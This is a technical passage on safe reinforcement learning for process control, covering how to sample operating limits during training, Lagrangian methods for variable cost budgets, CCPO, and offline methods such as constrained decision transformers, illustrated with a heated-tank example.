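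In *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*, Wu and Drgoňa (2026) prove a deterministic guarantee from finitely many training samples. Their condition restricts how fast the process may approach a limit. For the tank, the margin b − x at the next step must exceed a fixed fraction of the current margin. They assume that some sequence of actions satisfies this condition from every safe starting state. In their simulations, violations fell to zero as the number of samples grew. The assumption fails when an operator cuts the limit from 80 to 70 with the tank at 80, because the next temperature would have to be below 70 and the tank can cool only to 72.

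### How often each combination comes up

A probability guarantee averages over the draws, so a policy could fail on every example of some situation and still reach a 98% guarantee if that situation makes up less than 2% of the draws. Simple ways of drawing limits can make the most important situations far rarer than that.

An operator usually adds one limit at a time, but if a plant has 24 possible limits and the program switches each on with probability one half, it will rarely train on a single limit. There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, equally likely combinations, and only 24 of them have exactly one active limit. About 1.4 in every million training runs would therefore have a single active limit, while almost 98% would have between 7 and 17.

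Starting from a plant's standing set of limits doesn't help if the program still turns each limit on or off with equal probability. Only 24 of the 16.8 million possible combinations differ from any standing set by exactly one limit, so the program would rarely generate one of them.

The remedy is to draw the number of active limits first, then choose which ones. For example, the program could give zero, one and two limits a probability of one quarter each and spread the last quarter over 3 to 24. A million runs would then include 250,000 with a single limit, or more than 10,000 for each of the 24 limits. Another 250,000 would have two limits, or about 900 for each of the 276 possible pairs. If the plant has a standing set of limits, the program should draw the number of changes to that set instead.

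The values of the limits also need to be chosen carefully. If the program draws the tank's upper limit uniformly between 60 and 160, 60% of the draws lie above 100, a temperature the tank cannot exceed. In those runs, the policy can only learn to ignore the limit. One limit can also make another irrelevant. With the heater capped at 0.6, a tank that starts cold never gets near a temperature limit of 80. Counting the runs that come close to each limit can help catch both problems.

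Upper and lower limits on the same variable need to be sampled together. Sampling them from non-overlapping ranges, as in the FlexyAir study, keeps the lower limit from exceeding the upper one but excludes narrow bands, which operators may well request. Sampling the midpoint of the band and then its width allows narrow bands and still keeps the limits in order.

### Limits that no action can meet

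The plant can't satisfy some draws even though their limits don't contradict each other. Suppose the tank is at 78 when the limit drops from 80 to 70. With the heater off, the next temperature is 70.2, and the tank can't reach 70 or below until the step after that. The limit is infeasible for two readings, the current one and the next.

Now suppose the heater has a minimum setting of 0.8. Even at that setting, a tank at 78 degrees rises to 78.2 and eventually settles at 80, so the limit of 70 is permanently infeasible. Starting at 50 degrees only delays the violation until the eleventh step, because the minimum setting still heats the tank towards 80.

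A set of states is control invariant if, from every state in it, some action keeps the process in the set. If the set also lies within the limits, the controller can hold those limits indefinitely from any state in it. For the original tank under a limit of 70, the largest such set is every temperature up to 70. With the minimum setting of 0.8, the controller cannot hold the limit indefinitely from any starting temperature.

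In *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control*, Bo, Yin and Liu (2023) used a control invariant set to train a policy for a simulated chemical reactor. They started every training run inside the set and rewarded the policy for staying there. In 10,000 test runs, an average of 8.42% left the set, against 34.30% when training runs started anywhere within the reactor's physical limits. With five times as much training, the figures were 4.84% and 14.58%. The two versions also had different rewards, so the difference can't be attributed to the starting states alone.

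They exclude other start states on the grounds that their reactor cannot recover once it leaves the set. The tank, however, can recover from 78 under a limit of 70, and an operator who cuts the limit puts it in that position. A program that removes every infeasible start would therefore remove the examples that matter most. Their limits were also fixed, whereas randomized limits need a new invariant set for each draw.

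Dropping a sampled limit makes sense only if the limit is permanently infeasible and the operator's software would also reject it. Otherwise, the policy will face limits on the plant that were left out of training. To test whether a limit is permanently infeasible for the tank, the program can simulate the tank with the heater at its minimum and check whether the temperature reaches the limit and stays there. For a plant with many variables, this check requires an optimisation, which can make it the slowest part of the loop.

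Alternatively, the program can relax the limit to the closest achievable value. With the minimum setting of 0.8, it would score the tank against 80 instead of 70 once the tank has settled. After a temporary cut, it would penalise only the avoidable violations. Without this adjustment, runs with unachievable limits can dominate the loss. Under a squared penalty with a weight of 1, a tank stuck 30 degrees above its limit adds 900 per step, while a tank one degree too hot adds 1.

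When two limits conflict, the engineer has to decide which one takes priority. Suppose an operator sets a tank's minimum temperature to 80 for quality and its maximum to 70 for safety. With equal squared penalties, the best temperature is 75, which violates both limits. Weighting the safety penalty ten times more heavily gives 70.9, which is still above the safety limit. If the penalties are instead proportional to the violation, the same weighting keeps the tank at 70. Proportional penalties are better suited to ranked limits, as long as the ranking still applies when a small violation of one limit would avoid a large violation of the other.

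A program can also learn which sampled values to avoid. In *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies*, Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2019) randomized the bodies of simulated robots over ranges that included impossible bodies. Their method samples more often where the current policy earns high rewards, while a second term keeps the distribution from becoming too narrow. For a hopping robot, the torso size range shrank from −0.1 to 0.2 down to 0.0015 to 0.09, and seven repetitions gave similar results.

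This is risky for limits because the method judges whether a task is possible by how well the policy does on it. It can therefore drop limits that are difficult but achievable, and operators are likely to need those. High reward isn't a reliable sign of a sensible setting either, since the hopping robot's learned friction range still included negative values.

### Changing the limit during a run

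If a policy sees only the current temperature and limit, changing the limit partway through a run is equivalent to starting a new run at the current temperature with the new limit. A tank at 80 whose limit has just dropped to 70 needs the same action as one that started at 80 with a limit of 70. The program can therefore cover sudden cuts to the limit by drawing some start temperatures independently of the limits, so that some runs start above their limit.

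Starting some runs above their limit also gives more examples of recovery. In a 100-step run where the limit drops once, from 80 to 70, the tank may be above the new limit for only two readings, so most of the run shows ordinary operation. The program can instead start a fifth of the runs above their limit and spend less time simulating long stretches where nothing changes.

Policies that use past measurements need training runs in which the limit actually changes partway through, because their inputs include how the process reached its current state. The program should also choose the time of the change randomly, or the policy may learn to expect it at a fixed step. It should loosen limits as well as tighten them. When the limit goes from 70 back to 80, the policy should heat the tank again, but a policy trained only on tightened limits may not do so.

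Some DPC policies choose all their actions at once. In *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026), the network runs once at the start of each simulated run and outputs the complete sequence. Adding unexpected limit changes partway through a run would not teach such a policy to respond to them, because it has already chosen the remaining actions. The policy can still respond on a plant if the controller runs it again at every step and uses only the first action, as MPC does. Its training then needs to include runs that start outside the limits.

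### Widening the ranges and the cost of caution

Broad ranges can be too difficult early in training, so a curriculum starts with easy cases and expands the distribution as the policy improves. For the tank, training could begin with limits between 75 and 85, widen the range to between 60 and 90 once violations are rare, and then add sudden cuts to the limit. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends keeping some earlier cases throughout training, because a policy can forget them, and checking that the final distribution covers the conditions of actual use.

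Wide randomization can also make a policy cautious everywhere. The same lecture notes describe how training across very different dynamics can favour actions that are safe for all of them, even when the robot has its nominal dynamics. The earlier example of the tank with the unknown heater gain shows why this happens when the policy can't observe the quantity that varies. When the policy can observe the limits, the caution comes from the network's errors.

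Suppose the network can hold the tank's temperature only to within one degree of its target, with every error in that range equally likely. Each extra degree earns one unit of profit, and each degree above the limit costs ten. The best target is 0.8 degrees below the limit. If training on a wider range of limits doubles the network's errors, the best target drops to 1.6 degrees below. This lowers profit at every limit, including the one the plant uses most.

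The DPC results fit this account. In the building, the policy used more heat than MPC and had no violations when the model was wrong. In a simulated aircraft, it stayed further from its control limits than a network that imitated MPC, and took slightly longer to settle. Drgoňa and colleagues attribute both results to averaging the loss over many samples. This is plausible, but they did not test it by repeating the experiments with narrower ranges or smaller penalty weights. Mozifian and colleagues provide more direct evidence about the effect of width. They found that a policy trained on the whole range of robot bodies could perform worse even on bodies where the task was possible.

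A larger network or longer training may reduce these errors. Leaving out limits that nobody will ever set also helps. The lecture notes advise robotics engineers to measure the important dynamics first and randomize only the uncertainty that remains. The equivalent for limits is to check the plant's record of operator changes, which shows how far each limit usually moves and which ones change together. The training program can draw limits from those ranges for most runs and from beyond them for a smaller share, so that training includes rare settings but they don't determine how the policy behaves in normal operation.

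## Training one policy for many cost budgets with Lagrange multipliers

In the examples so far, an engineer chose the weight on each penalty by hand. If the weight is too low, the policy violates its limits, and if it is too high, the policy gives up profit unnecessarily. With the Lagrangian method, the engineer instead sets a cost budget, and the training program raises the weight when the policy's cost is above the budget and lowers it when the cost is below.

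A Lagrange multiplier learned for one cost budget suits only that budget, so a policy that must accept different budgets at runtime needs a different multiplier for each.

### The combined objective

Let J_r be the policy's expected total reward over a run, J_c its expected total cost and d the budget. The engineer wants the highest J_r among the policies with J_c ≤ d. The Lagrangian method combines reward and cost in one number:

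L = J_r − λ(J_c − d)

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which is never negative. Each extra unit of cost lowers L by λ.

The aim is to find the policy with the largest L when λ is always set to make L as small as possible. If a policy exceeds its budget, increasing λ lowers L without limit, so that policy is never chosen. If a policy keeps to its budget, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the reward. The chosen policy is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that keep to the budget, as the engineer wanted.

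Real programs work in the opposite order. They pick a λ, improve the policy for it, and then adjust λ. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, build on an earlier proof that both orders give the same best value for a constrained Markov decision process. Training then repeats three steps:

1. The program simulates some runs with the current policy and updates two critics, one for future reward and one for future cost.
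2. It adjusts the policy to favour actions with a high value of A_r − λA_c. A_r is how much more reward an action brings than the policy's average action in the same state, and A_c is the same for cost.
3. It changes the multiplier to max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_c − d)), where Ĵ_c is the average cost in the latest runs and η is a step size.

If turning the heater up adds 2 units of reward and 1 unit of cost, the policy update encourages it when the multiplier on cost is 1 and discourages it when the multiplier is 3. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach as often the most practical way to train constrained policies. The multiplier should change more slowly than the policy, because the program can evaluate a multiplier only after the policy has adapted to it.

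### One budget, one price

Suppose the best reward that any policy can earn with a budget of d is 20√d. That is 100 for a budget of 25 and 200 for a budget of 100. At a price of λ, the best policy has the cost c that maximises

20√c − λc

which is c = 100/λ². For the cost to equal the budget, the multiplier has to be 10/√d, so 2 at d = 25 and 1 at d = 100. This is also the slope of the reward curve at d, or how much reward one more unit of budget buys.

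The update rule finds this multiplier by trial. With a budget of 25, a starting multiplier of 1 and a step size of 0.01, the first policy has a cost of 100. That is 75 over budget, so the multiplier rises by 0.75 to 1.75. The next two policies have costs of 32.7 and 30.0, and the multiplier slowly approaches 2. With a step size of 0.05, the multiplier rises to 4.75 in one update and the cost falls to 4.4, far below the budget, before the multiplier comes back down.

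When training ends, the engineer keeps the network and usually discards the multiplier λ. The network does not store the budget d. For a given λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the budget affects the policy only through λ. The policy trained for a budget of 25 is the best policy for λ = 2, and its cost stays at 25 if the operator changes the budget. It therefore earns half the reward it could when the budget is raised to 100, and violates the constraint when the budget is cut to 4.

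How the multiplier depends on the budget varies a lot between tasks. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained policies for eight simulated robot tasks at 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, with ten runs per setting. They plotted reward against cost to see the slope, and also trained at two budgets per task with the standard update. In one navigation task, increasing the budget from 10 to 25 raised the average reward from 6.6 to 22.8, about one unit of reward per unit of cost. In another, the same change brought no gain (42.4 against 41.8). For a simulated hopping robot, the slope is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter until about 300, and steep again beyond that.

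### Estimating the price for a new budget

An engineer who has trained at budgets of 25 and 100 has two prices, 2 and 1, and might estimate the rest with a straight line:

λ = 2 − (d − 25)/75

At a budget of 64, the line gives a multiplier of 1.48, but the correct value is 1.25. The policy is then safe but cautious, with a cost of about 46 and a reward of 135 instead of 160. At a budget of 4, the line gives 2.28, but the correct value is 5, so the policy's cost is about 19, nearly five times the budget.

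The curve 10/√d gets steeper as the budget d shrinks, so a straight line through two of its points lies above it between them and below it outside them. Between the points, the line gives too high a multiplier and the policy is too cautious; outside them, the multiplier is too low and the policy exceeds its budget. This happens at loose budgets too: at a budget of 160, the line gives a multiplier of 0.2, for which the optimal policy in this example would have a cost of 2,500. But exceeding the budget matters more when the budget is tight, because an operator who cuts a budget probably has a reason to worry about violations.

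The engineer should therefore train at a budget at least as tight as any that operators will ask for. Fitting a better curve is less reliable. Drawing the line on logarithmic scales gives exactly 5 at a budget of 4, but only because the example follows a power law. The hopping robot's slope falls and then rises, so a line through two points would miss this change.

In this example, no finite multiplier can enforce a budget of zero, because 10/√d grows without bound as d approaches zero. The update rule also fails at zero. Costs are never negative, so the average cost can't fall below the budget and the multiplier can never decrease. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) report in *SB-TRPO* that Lagrangian training for zero-cost tasks often produces policies that are either unsafe or too cautious to do the task. Their method drops the multiplier. At each update, it estimates the largest cost reduction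 that a small policy change could achieve, requires a fixed fraction of that reduction, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward.

They also object to positive budgets in principle, arguing that if any violation is a catastrophe, a budget of 25 is a tuning setting that doesn't belong in the problem statement. On a process plant, this objection applies to most safety limits but not to quantities like energy use or wear, where an adjustable budget makes sense.

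### When no price works

In the 20√d example, every positive budget has a multiplier that produces it. This isn't true of the heated tank. In the earlier 100-step run, which starts at 80 degrees and uses temperature as the reward, one violation on the last step adds 2 units of reward. Ten violations at the end add 83, because the tank gets hotter with each step. Heating at full power for the whole run causes 100 violations and adds 1,820.

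The reward per violation therefore rises with the number of violations, from 2 to 8.3 to 18.2. The best policy overheats the tank for the entire run if the multiplier is below 18.2 and never overheats it if the multiplier is above 18.2. No multiplier makes ten violations the best choice, so with a budget of 10, the multiplier hovers around 18.2 while the policy switches between the two extremes. When the engineer stops training, the result is whichever policy was current.

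Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the same point with a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in a third region between them. For almost any pair of multipliers, the best policy keeps the robot in one of the two regions permanently or ignores both. The correct multipliers are both 1, but every policy then scores the same, so they don't identify the right policy.

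Their remedy is to keep updating the multiplier while the policy runs. In training, the program draws multipliers at random and gives them to the policy as an input, so the network learns the best behaviour for every multiplier. At run time, the controller starts with a multiplier of zero and applies the usual update after each stretch of operation. As shown above, the policy's behaviour at a given multiplier doesn't depend on the budget, so the same network can serve any budget, and the operator's new budget only has to enter the run-time update.

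In the larger test, a simulated agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met these requirements. The accompanying theorem guarantees that the long-run average satisfies the constraints with certainty and that the reward comes close to the best possible. It assumes that the network has learned the best policy for every value of the Lagrange multipliers, and it does not cover any particular stretch of time. *Saute RL* (2022) questions whether the algorithm trains a policy that satisfies the constraint with certainty. On the tank, the method could meet the average budget of 10 by overheating for one whole run in ten, which few operators would accept.

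### How much the run-time update overspends

A changed budget takes effect only after the price has moved. In the 20√d example, suppose the operator cuts the budget from 100 to 25, so the price has to go from 1 to 2. Each update adds η times the excess cost to the multiplier, so the total excess on the way is

(new price − old price)/η

With a step size of 0.01, the policy exceeds the new budget by a total of 100 before it settles. With 0.05, the net total is 20, but the first run exceeds the budget by 75 and the following runs fall well below it. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026), which extends the method to groups of agents, shows that smaller steps reduce the long-run violation. The engineer has to weigh this benefit against a slower response to the operator.

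The form of the multiplier update also affects how often episodes violate the constraint. In an experiment where the costs change after training, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) adds 0.01 to the multiplier after an episode that violates the constraint and subtracts 0.01 after one that doesn't. If the multiplier settles at a positive value under such a rule, about half the episodes violate the constraint, because the increases and decreases must balance. For a violation rate of 5%, the increase would have to be 19 times the decrease. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the standard update during deployment, which changes the multiplier in proportion to the excess cost over the budget.

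### Giving the policy the budget

A policy that receives the budget as an input can adjust in the first run after the budget changes, but adding the input isn't enough. Suppose training gives the policy budgets of 25 and 100 equally often but uses a single multiplier for both. Each unit of cost then carries the same penalty under either budget, so the same cost is optimal for both. The multiplier settles where the average cost matches the average budget, so the policy has a cost of 62.5 under either budget, which is two and a half times the limit for an operator who enters 25.

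Random limits on a variable cause a similar problem. Suppose the best reward at cost c is 20√c under one limit and 40√c under another, with a budget of 25 for each. A shared multiplier settles at about 3.16, where the policy's cost is 10 under the first limit and 40 under the second. The two costs average exactly 25, but the policy breaks the second limit far too often.

The multiplier therefore has to depend on the budget, and on the limit if that varies too. The program can keep a separate multiplier for each budget if there are only a few, or train a small network to compute the multiplier from the budget if budgets vary continuously. Such a network may be harder to train. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* reports that multiplier networks can amplify the oscillations of ordinary Lagrangian training, because an update for one input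 also changes the multiplier for others.

Both critics also need the budget as an input, even though the reward and cost functions are the same for every budget. A critic predicts future reward or cost, which depends on how the policy acts later, and the policy will act differently with a budget of 100 than with a budget of 25.

Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019) trained an early policy of this kind in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*. At each step, the policy receives the remaining budget and chooses an action and the budget for later steps. If no single action matches the budget, it picks at random between a lower-cost and a higher-cost one, with probabilities that make the expected cost equal the budget. Training samples starting budgets evenly from the whole range, because a policy that explores only for reward rarely takes cautious routes.

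Carrara and colleagues compared one such policy with ten policies, each trained at a different fixed multiplier, in a simulated phone dialogue and on a simulated highway. The single policy did almost as well. On the highway, the cost was the share of time spent in the oncoming lane. With a budget of zero, the policy still spent about 10% of the time there because the critic underestimated the cost. The method also chooses from a short list of actions, such as changing lane or speeding up, so it would need changes before it could set a valve to any position.

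### Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization

Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization (CCPO), by Yao and colleagues, handles continuous actions and learns online, by interacting with a simulator. They describe it as the first successful online method whose policy adapts safely to unseen budgets without retraining. CCPO first trains a few policies at fixed budgets to collect data, then uses that data to train one policy for all budgets.

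Its critics separate the budget from everything else:

Q(s, a, d) = ψ₁(s, a)z₁(d) + … + ψ_M(s, a)z_M(d)

The features ψ depend only on the state s and the action a, and the factors z depend only on the budget d. There is one such critic for reward and one for cost. Data from every budget helps train the same features, and a prediction for a new budget needs only new values of z. In the example above, one term is enough, with ψ = 20 and z = √d.

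Yao and colleagues assume in their theory that each z is a polynomial in the budget plus a small random remainder. This assumption is reasonable between the trained budgets but weaker near zero. For example, a quadratic fitted to a reward of 20√d at budgets d = 20, 40 and 60 predicts 109.0 at a budget of 30, where the true value is 109.5. At a budget of zero, it predicts 44 instead of 0.

The second part calculates a price for each budget directly from the critics. For a given budget, the program looks for the action probabilities with the highest predicted reward, subject to two conditions: the predicted cost stays within the budget, and the probabilities stay close to those of the current policy. The solution has a simple form:

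new probability ∝ old probability × exp((Q_r − λQ_c)/T)

Q_r and Q_c are the two critics' predictions. The Lagrange multiplier λ and the temperature T, which controls how strongly the probabilities shift, come from solving a convex problem in those two variables. Every local optimum of a convex problem is global, so a standard solver can handle it reliably.

Suppose the policy chooses equally between low, medium and high heat, with predicted rewards of 10, 14 and 16 and predicted costs of 0, 1 and 3. With T = 2 and a price of 2, the new probabilities are 21%, 58% and 21%, and the expected cost is 1.21. With a price of 4, they are 49%, 49% and 2%, and the expected cost is 0.56. A tighter budget therefore leads to a higher price and less use of high heat. The program can calculate the price and probabilities for any budget without simulating runs at that budget.

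The last step is ordinary supervised learning. The program computes the improved probabilities for many budgets, then trains the policy network, which takes the budget as an input, to reproduce them. Limiting how far the policy can move in one update keeps training stable.

### What the violation bound covers

Yao and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the policy's cost can exceed a budget that was not among the trained ones:

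J_c − d ≤ k · B(p) · σK√M / N^β(p)

N is the number of budgets used to collect data, M the number of terms in the critic, K the largest size of its features, and σ the spread of the remainder that the polynomials miss. B and β depend only on the polynomial degree p, while k depends on the confidence level and is about 2 for 95%. The bound falls as N grows, and it falls faster when p is higher.

The bound assumes that the critics factorise as described, that the remainder is normally distributed, and that the trained budgets divide the range evenly. It leaves out the policy network's errors in the supervised step, and an engineer can't calculate it in advance because σ is unknown. In practice, the bound implies that adding evenly spaced budgets should help. The 20√d example suggests that the normality assumption is most doubtful for very tight budgets, where the polynomial's error is large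 and always in the same direction.

### How it compared with simpler methods

Yao and colleagues tested CCPO on simulated ball, car, drone and ant robots. In the Circle tasks, a robot earned reward for circling and incurred cost outside a safe region. In the Run tasks, it earned reward for speed and incurred cost for crossing boundaries or going too fast. They collected data at budgets of 20, 40 and 60, then tested at budgets from 10 to 70 in steps of 5. Ten of the test budgets were new, including four outside the trained range.

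They compared two simpler approaches. One appends the budget to the state and trains with a standard Lagrangian algorithm, either SAC or DDPG. The other trains a separate policy at each of the three budgets, with PPO or the related algorithm TRPO, and linearly interpolates or extrapolates from the actions of the two policies with the nearest budgets. For a budget of 30, it averages the actions for 20 and 40. For a budget of 10, it takes 1.5 times the action for 20 minus half the action for 40.

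The table gives the average amount by which cost exceeded the budget, with the average reward in brackets:

| Task | CCPO | Budget appended, SAC | Budget appended, DDPG | Combined policies, PPO | Combined policies, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.59 (711) | 5.32 (774) | 2.81 (763) | 3.11 (638) | 4.50 (699) |
| Car-Circle | 1.60 (406) | 12.18 (332) | 14.48 (449) | 9.09 (440) | 7.84 (461) |
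| Drone-Circle | 0.32 (631) | 13.24 (694) | 19.62 (735) | 0.45 (393) | 6.55 (381) |
| Drone-Run | 0.23 (459) | 8.66 (356) | 11.33 (245) | 9.46 (399) | 47.97 (462) |
| Ant-Run | 3.13 (661) | 8.47 (616) | 23.69 (595) | 5.16 (636) | 0.22 (630) |

Appending the budget led to much larger violations than CCPO in every task. On Drone-Circle, the average violation was 13.24 with SAC and 0.32 with CCPO, although the SAC policy earned 10% more reward. Yao and colleagues think there were too few training budgets for the network to learn to tell them apart.

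On Ant-Run, the simpler method of combining TRPO policies beat CCPO by Yao and colleagues' own criterion, which puts safety before reward. The combined policies exceeded the budget by 0.22 on average, against 3.13 for CCPO, and earned 5% less reward. Combining policies isn't a dependable alternative, though, because its average violation on Drone-Run was 47.97. A manoeuvre halfway between two good ones may be bad, and Yao and colleagues attribute the poor drone results to complicated dynamics.

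In a second comparison, the TRPO policies were trained on six budgets instead of three. Their average violation fell from 16.72 to 12.49, while CCPO averaged 0.69 with three budgets. This comparison leaves out Ant-Run, the one task where TRPO had won. With Ant-Run included, the three-budget averages would be 13.4 for TRPO and 1.2 for CCPO, so CCPO would still do much better.

Yao and colleagues also removed one part of CCPO at a time. Without the factored critic, the average violation rose from 0.32 to 8.67 on Drone-Circle but barely changed on Ball-Circle. Without the calculation of a Lagrange multiplier for each budget, the violation on Drone-Circle rose to 2.36. The critic seems to matter most for staying within the budget when the dynamics are hard. CCPO needs more computation than ordinary Lagrangian training because it solves the convex problems.

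These tests all used simulated robots with cost budgets of at least 10. A plant operator who wants almost no violations would need a tight budget, where the example suggests that the Lagrange multipliers are hardest to predict.

### Online methods since then

Much of the later online work keeps the budget fixed and makes the multiplier steadier. The standard update sums past constraint violations, like the integral term of a PID controller, and tends to overshoot in the same way. A 2020 method adds proportional and derivative terms to reduce this. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) aims to avoid manual tuning by using active disturbance rejection, a control technique that estimates disturbances and corrects for them.

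For a fixed policy, L is linear in λ, so the multiplier that minimises it jumps from zero to the highest allowed value as the cost goes over the budget. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a quadratic term, which makes the best multiplier rise smoothly with the cost.

No single update rule is clearly better at all budgets. When Spoor and colleagues compared the standard update with a PID version, the ranking changed between tasks and between budgets for the same task. In a navigation task with a budget of 10, the standard update had an average cost of 9.1 and the PID version 27.5. In another with a budget of 25, both met the budget and the PID version earned more reward. They tried only one set of PID gains, with the derivative term switched off, so better tuning might change this. Results also varied widely between repetitions, and Spoor and colleagues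 ask whether engineers should train at a stricter budget than they need.

Applied work also commonly uses a fixed budget. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains vehicle controllers under a budget on measured power. Training sets the multiplier automatically for each vehicle and task, so the engineer doesn't have to choose an energy weight by hand, but the resulting policy still reflects a single multiplier value.

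Research on training from recorded data has made more progress with adjustable budgets, but handling several budgets at once remains difficult even there. *CORMA* (2026) reports that an established method from this research, which adapts to new values of a single budget, severely violates unseen combinations of budgets.

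## Training from recorded operating data

Every method described so far needs either a simulator or a plant on which engineers may experiment, and many sites have neither. An accurate simulator of a whole process unit takes a lot of work to build, and few managers will let an untrained controller try out valve positions on equipment that can overheat. But most plants have years of logged temperatures, flows and valve positions. *Beyond Hard Constraints* describes a similar situation in shipping. A navigation policy can't practise near-collisions in the Singapore Strait, but it can learn from an archive of the positions, speeds and headings that vessels there constantly broadcast.

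Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset like this, without testing actions on the plant. Offline safe reinforcement learning adds a cost and a cost budget. Each record holds a state, the action that followed and the next state. From these, the engineer can usually calculate the reward and cost afterwards and, as with simulated steps, recalculate the cost for a different limit.

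### What a log can teach

Some shifts go better than others, so a policy that copies the good ones can outperform the average operator. But operating logs don't include the results of actions that nobody took.

Suppose the tank's operators always kept the heater between 0.7 and 0.9 during normal running. A critic trained on their log will still return a prediction for a heater power of 0.2, but it will be unreliable because the log has no data near that value. In a simulator, the policy would try 0.2 and the critic would learn from the result, but offline training can't correct the error this way. Training also favours actions with high predicted reward, so it tends to pick the ones the critic overestimates. Offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded actions in various ways.

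Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that errors in predicted cost do more damage than errors in predicted reward. If every reward prediction is 3 too high, the same action still ranks highest, but if every cost prediction is 3 too low and the budget is 10, the policy will accept a true cost of 13.

The chiller-plant controller of Luo and colleagues learned from its own operating data and could keep collecting more. The methods below learn only from data already recorded. They accept a new budget at run time, and their published tests vary that budget but not the limit on a variable.

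### A sequence model that receives the remaining budget

The constrained decision transformer (CDT) of Liu and colleagues uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, instead of a critic. The transformer predicts the next action from a sequence of recent steps, each consisting of the reward still to come, the cost still to come, the state and the action.

In training, the first two numbers come from the log. If a 100-step run of the tank had six violations, four of them from step 50 onwards, the program labels step 50 with a remaining cost of 4. The network then learns which actions operators took in that state when four more violations followed. The loss for each step is

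−log π(a | inputs) − w × H

where π(a | inputs) is the probability the policy gives to the recorded action a, H is the entropy of the policy, which measures how spread out its choices are, and w is a small weight. The first term rewards imitation and the second keeps the policy from becoming overconfident.

On the plant, the targets replace the recorded totals:

1. The operator enters a cost budget, say 10, and the engineer has set a target reward, say 70.
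2. The network receives both targets with the current state and the recent history, and returns an action.
3. The program subtracts the reward and cost of that step from the targets.
4. The network receives the reduced targets at the next step, and the cycle repeats.

The requested reward and cost limit may be impossible to meet together. Suppose the best recorded run with a cost of at most 10 earned a reward of 70, and someone asks for 90 under the same limit. The log doesn't show which target to give up, so Liu and colleagues add artificial examples. If the best run had a cost of 8, the program copies it, adds 20 to the copy's reward labels and 2 to its cost labels, and puts the copy in the training data. The network learns to respond to an impossible request by imitating the best recorded run within the cost limit.

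With these copies, CDT met a budget of 10 on each of five simulated robot tasks, and its cost averaged 0.72 times the budget. Without them, it exceeded the budget on all five, and its cost averaged 1.54 times the budget. CDT also earned an average of 83 on a reward scale based on the data, where 100 is the best recorded run, against 71 for a policy that only imitated the safe runs.

When Liu and colleagues varied the budget without retraining, the actual cost rose with it, then levelled off once the budget exceeded the highest cost in the data. This is reassuring about loose budgets, but their data covered a wide range of costs and rewards because they generated it by training another safe reinforcement learning algorithm while gradually raising its budget. A plant whose operators aim for the same operating point every day will have a log that covers a much narrower range.

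### Targets that rarely occurred

CDT learns which actions came before a given result, but those actions didn't always cause it. Suppose that on a few days unrecorded draughts cooled the tank, so operators could run the heater hard without the temperature exceeding 80. A policy conditioned on high reward and no violations will copy those runs, because they had both, and overheat the tank on a day without draughts.

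Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, analyse how far the result can be from the targets. Assuming unlimited data, they bound the gap by a constant times

ε(1/α + 2)H²

Here H is the number of steps in a run, ε is the chance that a step departs from what a deterministic model of the plant predicts, and α is the probability that a recorded run had exactly the target reward and cost. With 100 steps and ε = 0.0001, the expression is 12 when one run in ten matches the targets and 102 when one in a hundred does. A 100-step run of the tank can't have more than 100 violations, so a bound of 102 is useless.

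With a reward that varies continuously, almost no run matches a target exactly, so α is best read as a rough measure of how common similar runs are. The inequality for cost, as printed, covers only how far the cost falls below its target, but an operator cares about how far it rises above. The same argument should work with the sign reversed.

Their method, RCDT, keeps CDT's inputs and its procedure at run time but changes the training loss to

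−W log π(a | inputs) − ηQ_r(s, a) + λQ_c(s, a)

W weights each recorded run as a whole, growing with the run's reward and shrinking as its cost passes a reference value, so rare good runs count for more. Q_r and Q_c are critics for reward and cost, η is a fixed weight, and λ is a Lagrange multiplier adjusted during training. RCDT brings back critics and their errors, but the imitation term still keeps the policy close to the recorded behavior.

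The multiplier follows a single reference cost for each dataset, while the policy has to serve many budgets. One multiplier value suits only one budget, as explained in the previous section. Including the cost target among the inputs may make up for this, but the published results are averages over three budgets, so they don't show whether it does.

On those averages, RCDT stayed within budget on 29 of 34 simulated tasks and CDT on 23. RCDT also earned more reward, most clearly in simulated driving (0.69 against 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1). At worst, RCDT reached 2.46 times the budget, on a task where a car drives in circles inside a boundary.

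### Joining parts of different runs

Suppose one recorded run of the tank warms up quickly and then overheats, while another warms up slowly and then holds 79 degrees. The best policy would combine the fast warm-up of the first with the steady running of the second, but no run in the log has both. Methods that imitate whole runs struggle with this kind of combination, which is called stitching. Methods that learn a critic do it naturally, because the value of being at 79 degrees doesn't depend on how the tank got there.

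Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GAS*, try to get the same benefit without those critics. On the task they checked, CDT did about as well with a memory of one step as with ten, so they replaced the transformer with a plain network that takes only the current step as input. That suits the tank, where the policy needs to know only the temperature, but may not suit a plant with long delays or missing measurements.

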